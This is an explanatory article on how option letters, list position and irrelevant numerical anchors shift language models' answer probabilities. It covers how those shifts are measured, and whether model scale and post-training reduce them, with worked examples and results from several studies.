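# How model scale and instruction tuning change prompt-induced confidence biases in language models

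## Prompt-induced biases and the stages of model training

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. When asked a factual question, it therefore produces an answer and also gives each candidate answer a probability. That probability is the model's confidence, and it depends on the whole prompt, including parts that have no bearing on which answer is right. The letter beside an option, the option's place in the list and an unrelated number in the previous sentence can all raise or lower it. While researchers have been documenting these effects, models have grown and developers have added several rounds of training after the first. It is not obvious that either change should weaken the effects, or what it would mean if it did.

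### One question, three biases

*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) uses the question of how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died (78). In an example with invented figures, a prompt offers four options, A. 64, B. 72, C. 78 and D. 79, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.08, 0.12, 0.60 and 0.20. We can then change the prompt, using the same manipulations as researchers, without changing any fact about Gandhi.

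| Change to the prompt | Probability of 78 |
|---|---|
| None: 78 stands third, under C | 0.60 |
| 78 moves to the top of the list, under A | 0.69 |
| 78 stays third, but the letters run C, D, A, B down the list | 0.66 |
| 78 moves to the top but keeps the letter C | 0.63 |
| Original list, after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 79" | 0.50 |

When 78 stays in place and only its letter changes, any consistent effect is label bias, a preference for certain answer words or option letters regardless of the question. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, give the example of a model that prefers "yes" to "no" whatever the input. When 78 keeps its letter but moves up the list, the effect is position bias, a preference for an option because of its place. The slot machine produces anchoring, a shift of a numerical judgment towards an irrelevant number given beforehand. Psychologists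 first studied anchoring in people. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a question about African countries in the United Nations, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) puts the same question to language models.

Many experiments make only the change in the second row, where an option's letter and position change together. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) move the correct option from A to D while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for the first position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, and with only one ordering, the result could not show whether the letter or the position mattered.

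Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. They shuffled the letters in one test, and in another they removed the letters and scored the option texts. They concluded that letters matter more than position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) judges the shuffling test inconclusive because its results varied so much between models, and replaces the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. Unless a study takes a step like these, it is safest to read its "position bias" as a mixture of the two effects.

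Anchoring needs its own control, because a sentence about a slot machine might change the probabilities regardless of the number in it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compare each anchored prompt with a version that replaces the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. They also average over 20 random option orders, which removes most of the effects of option letter and position.

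### Bias and noise

One question cannot establish a bias. Almost any trivial edit to a prompt moves the probabilities a little, and what matters is whether the movements agree in direction across questions. Suppose two models each answer five questions, and for each question a researcher records how much an option gains when it moves to A:

- First model: +0.08, +0.05, +0.11, +0.06, +0.10
- Second model: +0.12, −0.09, +0.07, −0.11, +0.01

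The typical shift is 0.08 in both models, ignoring sign. The signed average is +0.08 for the first model and exactly zero for the second, so only the first has a prompt-induced bias. The second model's instability is also a fault, but its errors, unlike the first model's, cancel out over a long test.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, express this distinction as an identity. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears under each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The positional skew is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of the answers to those questions. A common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, then equals the flip rate times the skew.

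A model that flips on 10% of four-option questions and answers A every time on those has a skew of 0.433 and a score of 0.043. A model that flips on half the questions, and on those answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time, has a skew of 0.087 and the same score. A published score may therefore fall because the model flips on fewer questions or because its answers are less skewed on the questions where it flips. A skew near zero does not rule out bias, because questions on which the model favours A can cancel out questions on which it favours D.

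### Reading confidence off a model

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters as the next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens. If C receives 0.48 and the four letters together receive 0.80, the raw confidence in C is 0.48 and the confidence normalised over the letters is 0.60. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both and uses the normalised form for its main results. The choice probably matters most for models without instruction tuning, because their training does less to make them reply with a bare letter. Neither figure reflects the final answer of a model that writes out its reasoning first.

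Researchers can also leave the letters aside and score the text of each answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which penalises long answers, so many studies divide by the number of tokens L:

s(a | q) = (1/L) Σ log p(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

They then exponentiate the scores and divide each by the total, so that the candidates' probabilities add up to one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives both the summed and averaged versions of the score, and Owusu and Feldman use the averaged one. Averaging can make the same model appear less confident. For example, if two answers of two tokens each have probabilities in a ratio of 4 to 1, averaging reduces the ratio to 2 to 1.

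A free-text answer contains no probability. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, search up to ten generated tokens for the expected answer, then check the result against log-probabilities. Without such a check, or many repeated samples, a researcher sees only whether the answer changed and would miss a shift like the one from 0.60 to 0.69 in the Gandhi example.

Finally, the model can state its confidence as a percentage. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This stated probability is different from the token probability, which depends heavily on the prompt after which it is measured. For identical answers, the average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Comparing the confidence of two models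 therefore makes sense only if it is measured the same way for both.

None of these methods directly measures credence, the degree of belief a model may hold in a claim, as distinct from the confidence its output shows. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a model represents internally from how the model turns that representation into an answer, and the answer can fail to match the representation.

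### Measuring a shift

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). When 78 is in its original place, its probability is 0.60 and its log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. At the top of the list, its probability is 0.69 and its log-odds are 0.80. The difference, 0.39, is the pull, the size of the bias in log-odds. The same pull would raise an answer that starts at 0.95 to only about 0.97, a gain of less than two percentage points, compared with nine for 78.

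One reason to prefer the log-odds scale is that a constant bias towards a letter shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question, while the shift in probability varies. This assumes that the model's preference for a letter is independent of its belief about the option text beside it. Zheng and colleagues treat the observed probability of a letter as proportional to the product of these two terms. If the preference for A is 1.5 times that for every other letter, the odds of the option beside A rise by half on every question, and the log-odds rise by 0.41.

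Total variation distance compares two whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Before the slot-machine sentence, the options 64, 72, 78 and 79 had probabilities of 0.08, 0.12, 0.60 and 0.20. Suppose that after it they have 0.06, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.34. The differences are 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.14, and half their sum is 0.14, which is the total probability that moved from the other three options to 79. Reif and Schwartz use the same formula for label bias but compare the model's probabilities with an even split, so a model that averages 0.55 on "yes" and 0.45 on "no" over a balanced test scores 0.05.

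The distance has no sign, so noise increases it just as bias does. Studies of anchoring also need a directional measure, such as the model's expected answer, which in this example moves towards the anchor, from 76.4 to 76.9 years.

### From text prediction to assistant

Every model starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust its parameters (the numerical weights whose count gives a model's size) until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names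 Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is a form of post-training that keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token but trains on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training, another form, uses comparisons between whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several responses they prefer, developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of these methods, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is right (*OLMo-Detect*,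 2026). Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

Small models can be trained with less compute through distillation. Developers train the small model on a larger model's responses or push its output probabilities towards the larger model's, so it may well acquire the larger model's biases too. None of these standard objectives is defined in terms of option letters or slot machines, so if post-training changes the biases, it mostly does so as a by-product.

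The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose base versions went through a "midtraining" phase that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version will miss any effects of that earlier training.

### Why most comparisons between models mislead

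Small and large models rarely differ only in size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from a single model family. The developers put their flagship models through four stages of post-training, but distilled the dense models of 14 billion parameters and below from larger ones. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter chat model with the 32-billion one therefore means comparing two training methods as well as two sizes. Comparisons across developers make it even harder to isolate the effect of size, because architecture and pretraining data differ too.

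*Pythia* (2023) offers a cleaner test of scale because its models share the same architecture and order of training data at every size. But the largest has 12 billion parameters, and Fouilhé and colleagues put the suite's training data at 300 billion tokens, compared with a reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. Such suites are very rare in languages other than English, so *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) uses Chinese models trained for the study, the largest of which has 1.4 billion parameters.

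Researchers can better isolate the effects of tuning by comparing a matched pair, a base model and the tuned model made from it. Both have the same size, architecture and pretraining, so a difference in bias points to post-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) instead studies architecture, and compares only base models so that post-training doesn't affect the results. Closed commercial models can't be paired this way, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that researchers who have only those models can't separate the effect of post-training from the identity of the model. Open families such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 include a saved version from after each training stage, so researchers can see whether a change appeared after SFT, after DPO or later.

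Comparisons between paired base and tuned models can also mislead. Reif and Schwartz warn that the tuning data of Llama-2's chat models probably included some of their test tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is an imperfect match for Qwen2.5-7B because, as Owusu and Feldman note, it descends from a version specialised in mathematics. Tuned models also usually receive their prompts inside a chat template, a set of markers around the user's and the model's turns. If the base model gets plain text, some of the measured difference may come from the format.

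The first question is whether letters, positions and irrelevant numbers affect models less as the models grow and as developers tune them. If a shift does get smaller, the second question is whether the model's credence has become steadier or training has taught the model to disregard the feature in its output, even if its underlying credence still moves. The shift in probability may also shrink because of the log-odds arithmetic discussed earlier. If a tuned model gives 0.95 where its base version gave 0.60, the same shift in log-odds will change its probability less.

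## Three explanations for a smaller bias and what each predicts

A prompt may shift a tuned model's probabilities less than its base version's because the tuned model's credence is steadier, because training has taught it to ignore surface features (trained insensitivity), or because its probabilities have become so extreme that the prompt barely changes them (sharpening). Researchers have found support for parts of all three explanations, but few papers develop any of them into a complete theory. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

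### Content and pull

It helps to split a model's log-odds into two terms. Take a question with two options. Let L be the log-odds that the content of the question and its options gives to one of them, and let b be the pull that a surface feature adds:

log-odds = L + b

If L is 0.85, the model gives the option a probability of 0.70. A feature with a pull of 0.5 raises the log-odds to 1.35 and the probability to 0.79, a shift of 0.094.

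A single prompt gives only the sum of L and b. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) recovers both terms by showing each pair of options in both orders. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the first slot are 1.35 in one order and −0.35 after the swap. Half the difference is L (0.85), and half the sum is b (0.5). Moving an option from second place to first raises its log-odds by 2b, because the option loses a disadvantage of b and gains an advantage of b.

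Buchanan and Foster asked seven models with public weights to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. These questions have no correct answer, so L measures a preference here, but the method works equally well for factual questions. They counted how often a model picked the same slot in both orders, which means position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk (average content term 6.1). It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk (4.2) and in 42% of those between portfolios of about equal value (1.8).

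The sum treats b as a constant, which is only roughly true. For Qwen3-8B, the same study estimates a pull of +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and −0.97 on a randomly chosen set. Gemma 4 31B has an average pull of about −0.6 on ordinary pairs, but when both options are the same portfolio, so that L is zero, it puts almost all its probability on one letter, which implies a pull of more than 8. The pull is much closer to constant in the two Llama models.

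Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fit a fuller version of the equation to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. Each option gets the score

s(aθ + c + δ)

θ is the language model's ability, a is how much the option's appeal changes with ability, and c is the option's baseline appeal, so aθ + c is the part that depends on the option's content. δ is the model's preference for the place where the option appears, and s is a sharpness factor that multiplies everything. Because each letter stayed in its usual place, δ mixes label bias with position bias.

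### Steadier credence

A larger model trained on more text usually retains more facts that bear on a question. For Gandhi's age at death, it may have his birth date, the date of his assassination and many sentences that give his age outright. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so each one increases L. If L rises from 0.85 to 2.54 while the pull stays at 0.5, the option order moves the probability only from 0.93 to 0.95, a shift of 0.027. Its effect on the log-odds is unchanged, but the probability moves less because the content alone already puts it close to 1.

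Knowing more might also reduce the pull of position itself. Fei and colleagues add a fallback to their equation, a fixed pattern of preferences over the answer slots that gains weight as questions get harder relative to a language model's ability. The final score is (1 − G) times the ordinary score plus G times the fallback score, where G runs from 0 to 1 and falls as ability rises. Suppose content favours an option by 1.0, the ordinary position preference adds 0.2 and the fallback preference is 1.0. Lowering G from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts position's contribution from 0.6 to 0.28 but only raises the total from 1.1 to 1.18, so a test with one option order would barely show the drop in bias.

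This mechanism is plausible, but the fit supports it only slightly. Removing the fallback lowers the equation's accuracy in predicting held-out answers from 70.7% to 70.5%. Owusu and Feldman's results are a bigger problem for this explanation. They found that certainty predicts resistance to anchors but accuracy does not, whereas more evidence should normally increase both certainty and accuracy.

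### Trained insensitivity

Instruction-tuning data often contain the same kind of task in many formats, with a right answer that doesn't depend on the format. If a surface feature sways the output, the model does worse on some of these examples, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. The easiest adjustment may be to cancel the feature's effect, which requires no new knowledge of Gandhi. In the example, L stays at 0.85 and the pull falls to 0.1, so the pull now moves the probability from 0.70 to 0.72, a shift of 0.021.

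Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning experiment shows that training can make a model nearly indifferent to option labels, almost independently of what the model prefers. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be close to risk-neutral and another to be clearly cautious. They then gave the original model and both trained versions pairs of identical portfolios and scored how evenly each model split its probability between the letters labelling them, with 1 for a perfectly even split. The original model scored 0.84, and both trained versions scored 0.99.

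However, their training objective was designed for invariance. An earlier objective, built around the target odds, scored 0.997 for the cautious version but only 0.61 for the near-neutral one. Ordinary instruction tuning does not explicitly penalize sensitivity to labels, so the experiment shows that a model can be trained to be insensitive to them, but not how insensitive a typical chat model is.

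### Sharpening

Preference training and reinforcement learning reward some responses over others, and a model can earn more reward by putting more probability on responses that were already likely. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by α. Sampling from the sharpened distribution improves reasoning accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning does, without changing any of the model's parameters. This suggests that a good part of post-training may be reweighting responses the model could already produce.

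Sharpening by a factor of three raises the starting L from 0.85 to 2.54 (three times the unrounded 0.847) and the pull from 0.5 to 1.5. The feature now moves the probability from 0.93 to 0.98, a shift of 0.056 before rounding. The bias is 40% smaller on the probability scale, even though the pull has tripled.

For a one-letter answer, sharpening is the same as lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two differ for longer answers, because lowering the temperature token by token does not account for how probable the possible continuations are. With more than two options, sharpening multiplies log-odds by a fixed factor only when one option is compared with one other. If we cube and rescale the four probabilities in the original Gandhi example, the log-odds of 78 against 79 triple from 1.10 to 3.30, but the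 log-odds of 78 against the other three options together rise more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.05. Studies that look for sharpening should therefore compare options two at a time.

Sharpening also has to act on both the pull and the content. Fei and colleagues assume this by letting s multiply both. If training amplified only the content, L would grow while b stayed the same, which in the example would look identical to having more evidence. Their results don't show which is right, since removing s lowers the equation's predictive accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

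### The same example under each explanation

| | L | b | Probability without feature | Probability with feature | Shift | b/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.094 | 0.59 |
| More evidence | 2.54 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| Weaker pull | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Sharpening by three | 2.54 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.056 | 0.59 |

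The prompt's pull has stayed the same in one case, shrunk in another and tripled in the third, but all three changes look like improvements if we measure the shift in probability.

The last column determines how often answers change. A feature reverses the model's choice only if it pulls against the favoured option and its pull is larger than L. If L is 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4 on five questions, a feature that pulls against the favoured option by 0.5 reverses the first two answers. Sharpening by a factor of three triples both L and the pull, so the same two answers change. If extra evidence tripled L but left the pull at 0.5, no answers would change. None would change either if L kept its original values and the pull fell to 0.1. These results assume that the model always gives its most probable answer. If it samples instead, sharpening makes its answers more consistent from one run to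 the next, which alone can lower the rate of changed answers.

One pair of models in Buchanan and Foster's study looks rather like sharpening. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the pull of position rose from 0.17 to 0.59, a factor of 3.4, while the effect of expected return on the log-odds rose by a factor of 4.2. In choices that traded return against risk, position decided 14.4% of comparisons for the small model and 15.0% for the large one. Calling the larger model "more biased" or "less biased" would leave out most of this change. The match with sharpening is imperfect, because the share decided by position rose from 38% to 59% for portfolios of about equal value, and the two models also differ in how much they avoid risk.

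The explanations can also combine. Let k be the sharpening factor, e the log-odds from extra evidence and r the fraction of the pull that remains after trained insensitivity. The tuned model's log-odds are then

k(L + e + rb)

and a researcher will measure a pull of krb. If k is 3 and r is 0.2, a pull of 0.5 becomes 0.3. Someone who ignored sharpening would report a 40% reduction, although training had removed 80% of the pull's strength relative to the content.

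### Extreme and resilient credences

Philosophers of probability distinguish how steady a credence is from how close it is to certainty. So far, more evidence has meant a higher L, which conflates the two. Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, calls a probability resilient if it changes little when we condition on further propositions. He measures resiliency as one minus the largest change that any proposition in a chosen set would produce. Joyce (2005), in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, distinguishes the balance of the evidence, meaning how strongly it favours one side, from its weight, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. Balance determines the value of a credence, and weight mostly determines how stable that value is.

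The wiki entry *credal resilience* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, illustrates this with a coin that someone has good reason to think is fair. After four heads, their credence in heads on the next toss stays close to 0.5. Suppose instead that two people each start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees two heads in three tosses and the other sees 599 in 998. Both should then have a credence of 0.6 that the next toss will be heads. If four tails follow, the first person's credence drops to 0.33 and the second's to 0.598. Measured over all possible results of those four tosses, the first credence has a resiliency of 0.73 and the second has a resiliency of 0.998.

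An extreme credence can also be fragile. Someone who looks at a clock may be 99% sure that it's about three o'clock, but will lose that confidence as soon as they hear that the clock stopped yesterday.

In log-odds, the four tails move the first person's credence by 1.10 and the second's by 0.01, although both started at 0.41. Greater weight can therefore shrink the shift at the same starting probability, which in our notation means a smaller b with the same L. This gives the steadier-credence explanation a second form, which also assumes that the model treats the irrelevant feature as weak evidence. Unlike the tails in the coin example, a slot machine is no evidence about Gandhi, and a perfectly rational agent would ignore it however little they knew. The assumption is not far-fetched for anchors, because in ordinary text a number just before a question is often related to the answer.

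In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) adapt the idea of resilience to language models. They pair each statement that a model's internal states mark as true with each of the other statements that the model doesn't reject. The statement's stability is the share of those pairings in which its probability stays above a threshold once the other statement is taken as given. Across three subject areas, the probability of a statement on its own explained 39 to 47% of the variation in its stability for the median model, so extremity and resilience are only partly related.

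A test should therefore include questions on which the right confidence is middling. If every question has a known answer, a better model will have a higher L on most of them, and we can't tell whether its credence has become more resilient or only more extreme. Suppose instead that a prompt describes an urn with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones and asks which colour a random draw will produce. More knowledge can't justify a confidence above 0.6 in red, so if the effect of option order shrinks while the confidence stays at 0.6, a higher L isn't the reason. Sharpening by three would raise the model's confidence in red from 0.60 to 0.77, which would be easy to see.

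### Why the same output can have different causes

Middling questions can expose sharpening, but they can't separate a resilient credence from trained insensitivity. Suppose two models both give an answer a probability of 0.70 wherever it appears in the list. In the first model, the internal estimate is 0.70 in every position. In the second, the internal estimate rises to 0.79 when the answer is listed first, but training has added a later step that subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of whichever answer is in that position, which brings the output back to 0.70. Asking more questions with shuffled options would not distinguish the two models, because the correction works on all of them.

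The two models respond differently to changes that the correction doesn't cover. Suppose that printing an answer in bold also adds 0.5 to the second model's internal log-odds, and that training never included bold options. Its output will rise to 0.79, while the first model's stays at 0.70. The models' internal states also differ. If the correction covered every possible feature, only this internal difference would remain, and it would be debatable whether it was a difference in credence. Someone who thinks a credence is just a set of dispositions to respond would say that the two models have the same one. But training covers a finite range of formats for any real model, so the distinction matters in practice.

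### Tests that separate the explanations

**Matched starting log-odds.** The simplest way to improve on a raw comparison is to select questions on which the base and tuned models start from the same log-odds. Suppose both start at 0.85, which is a probability of 0.70. If the tuned model has more evidence and an unchanged pull of 0.5, the feature will shift its probability by 0.094, as in the base model. If trained insensitivity has cut the pull to 0.1, the shift will be 0.021. If sharpening has tripled the pull to 1.5, the shift will be 0.21. So a sharpened model that looks less biased on the whole test should look more biased on the matched questions.

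Matching on starting confidence matters because it is a strong predictor of how much a model moves. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models with lower initial confidence were more easily persuaded, though persuasion is a very different kind of pressure from an option letter. Dies and colleagues control for starting confidence by matching pairs of statements on a probability read from the model's internal states. They then challenge the model's judgment of each statement three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable statement moved more on average. Only 11 of the confidence intervals lay entirely above zero, so the direction is fairly consistent but the size of the effect is uncertain.

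The weakness of matching is that it compares different questions. A sharpened model starts at 0.85 on questions where its base version was at only 0.28, and the pull on those questions may have been unusual to begin with. Plotting the tuned model's L against the base model's on the same questions avoids this problem. Pure sharpening puts the points on a straight line through zero with slope k and never changes which answer comes first. New evidence should scatter the points and move some wrong answers to the correct side of zero. Sharpening also makes a well-calibrated model overconfident, so it is relevant whether tuned models end up that way.

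**Unfamiliar surface changes.** Training probably includes shuffled options labelled A to D, but it is much less likely to include options labelled with rare symbols, or a lottery number in the middle of a question about a river. If a model has learned to cancel particular features, the pull should return towards its old size when the features are new. A more resilient credence should move little with either familiar or unfamiliar features. A pull that returns is therefore good evidence of trained insensitivity. A pull that stays small is harder to interpret, because the training may have generalised well or included the "unfamiliar" change after all.

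**Response to real evidence.** A model that ignored everything in its prompt would pass every test described so far that rewards a small shift. In an example from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), one method gives a confidence of 1.00 to every answer to a question about lenses, including the wrong one. It gets a perfect score for stability across equivalent answers and zero for sensitivity to different ones. Dies and colleagues likewise point out that a false belief that resists all counterevidence is very stable but not reliable.

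Researchers can check for this by adding a genuine clue and comparing its effect with the pull. A clue that is three times as likely if the answer is right should add 1.1 to the log-odds, which raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.875. In the starting model, the pull of 0.5 is 45% of the clue's effect. Sharpening triples both effects, so the percentage doesn't change. Selective training, which removes only the irrelevant effect, lowers the percentage to 9%. Blunt training dampens every response by the same factor, so the percentage stays at 45% but the clue has a much smaller effect.

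The clues have to vary in strength and novelty. A model with a lot of evidence behind its credence should barely react to a clue that repeats evidence it already has, but it should still change its answer when a clue is strong and new. Likewise, the second coin-watcher should change their estimate on learning that someone had faked the record of tosses. A low percentage can't by itself distinguish a well-behaved credence from a well-trained output, but it can rule out an unresponsive model.

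Internal measurements can help distinguish a steadier credence from trained insensitivity. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text) to estimate how likely the model considers a statement to be true. They can then change the surface feature and see how much the estimate moves. If both the estimate and the output move less than in the base model, that favours a steadier credence. If the estimate moves as much as in the base model while the output stays still, that favours trained insensitivity.

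There is some reason to expect a gap. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the important word combinations behind an answer changed their effect when the prompt template changed, even when the answer stayed the same. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and training could cancel a feature in a layer before the one the probe reads. Internal evidence is most convincing when it agrees with the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompt changes.

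The table sets out what each explanation predicts for a tuned model compared with its base version.

| Test | Steadier credence | Trained insensitivity | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull at matched starting log-odds | Unchanged if evidence only raised L; smaller if the credence is more resilient | Smaller for features covered in training | Larger |
| Rate of changed answers | Falls | Falls for features covered in training | Unchanged if the model gives its most probable answer |
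| Ranking of answers without the feature | Some errors corrected | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidence where 0.6 is right | Stays near 0.6 | Stays near 0.6 | Moves away from 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar surface change | No stronger than a familiar one | Pull returns towards its old size | Pull grows by the same factor as for familiar features |
| Real evidence | Strong new clues still change the answer; repeated ones have little effect | Normal response if training was selective; weak if it was blunt | Response grows by the same factor as the pull |
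| Internal estimate when the feature changes | Moves less | Moves about as much as before, while the output stays still | Moves about as much as before, while the output's log-odds move more |

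## Whether position bias shrinks as models grow

The most direct way to measure position bias is to put every correct answer in the same position, then move them all to another and measure the change in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2023. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024) that reordering changes an answer when a model is unsure between its leading options and prefers certain positions. Both groups tested models that are now several generations old. In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the test on eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose size is not public.

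### Moving the correct answer

Li and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered the whole benchmark four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. The spread is the model's highest accuracy across the four runs minus its lowest, in percentage points. They repeated this with four prompts, in which the model either answered directly or first wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought), with either five worked examples or none.

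| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

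Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces its position bias, but this fits the results with reasoning and no examples much better than the results for direct answers. When answering directly, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has the largest spread, but spread does not fall steadily with size among the others. Qwen3-235B has a spread of 12.1 points, compared with 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4 has 8.1, compared with 1.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has less than half as many parameters. Across the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and spread is −0.36, or 0.03 without Qwen3-1.7B. With reasoning and no examples, the correlation across all seven is −0.85.

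Sampling noise can't explain the gap between 12.1 and 6.6. If the four runs were independent and the model had an accuracy of 80%, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 0.7 points. Noise of that size could explain most of the differences between the lowest figures in the last column, so we shouldn't read much into the difference between 1.0 and 1.7.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of size here. Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B and both DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B has close to the same total as Qwen3-32B, but it uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. With five examples, the spread is 19.8 points for Qwen3-30B and 3.4 for Qwen3-32B. Distillation from larger models may also explain some of Qwen3-8B's steadiness.

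Worked examples can add their own bias if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. With examples, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answer moved from A to B. Of the two largest models of known size, examples barely change DeepSeek-V4's spread but raise DeepSeek-V3.2's by 8.5 points. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions, using a prompt that made B the answer to all three examples. When B was wrong on the test question, the models chose it only 1 or 2% of the time. The cue therefore had little effect on these commercial models, but without smaller versions for comparison we can't attribute that to their size.

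English is the easiest case. Li and colleagues also ran a translated version of the benchmark, with 1,425 questions per language, using the reasoning prompt without examples.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
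| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

With this many questions, chance could account for a spread of about two points, but not 20 or 30. Larger models generally have smaller spreads, and DeepSeek-V4 is steady in all five languages. But GPT-5.2 has a larger spread in Chinese than Qwen3-1.7B, and GPT-5.2's average over the other four languages, 9.2 points, matches Qwen3-8B's. Some of the outliers may come from formatting errors rather than position preferences, because the scoring accepts only an exact match with the right letter, and an error that is more common at one position would also widen the spread.

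A second experiment placed one useful document among 19 irrelevant ones and moved it through five positions. Averaged over four languages, the spread across positions was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.1 for both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. With only 500 questions per language, chance could produce a spread of several points, so the results above 8 billion parameters are hard to tell apart. Overlooking a document also deprives the model of evidence, so this failure differs from preferring option A.

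### Why a better model changes fewer answers

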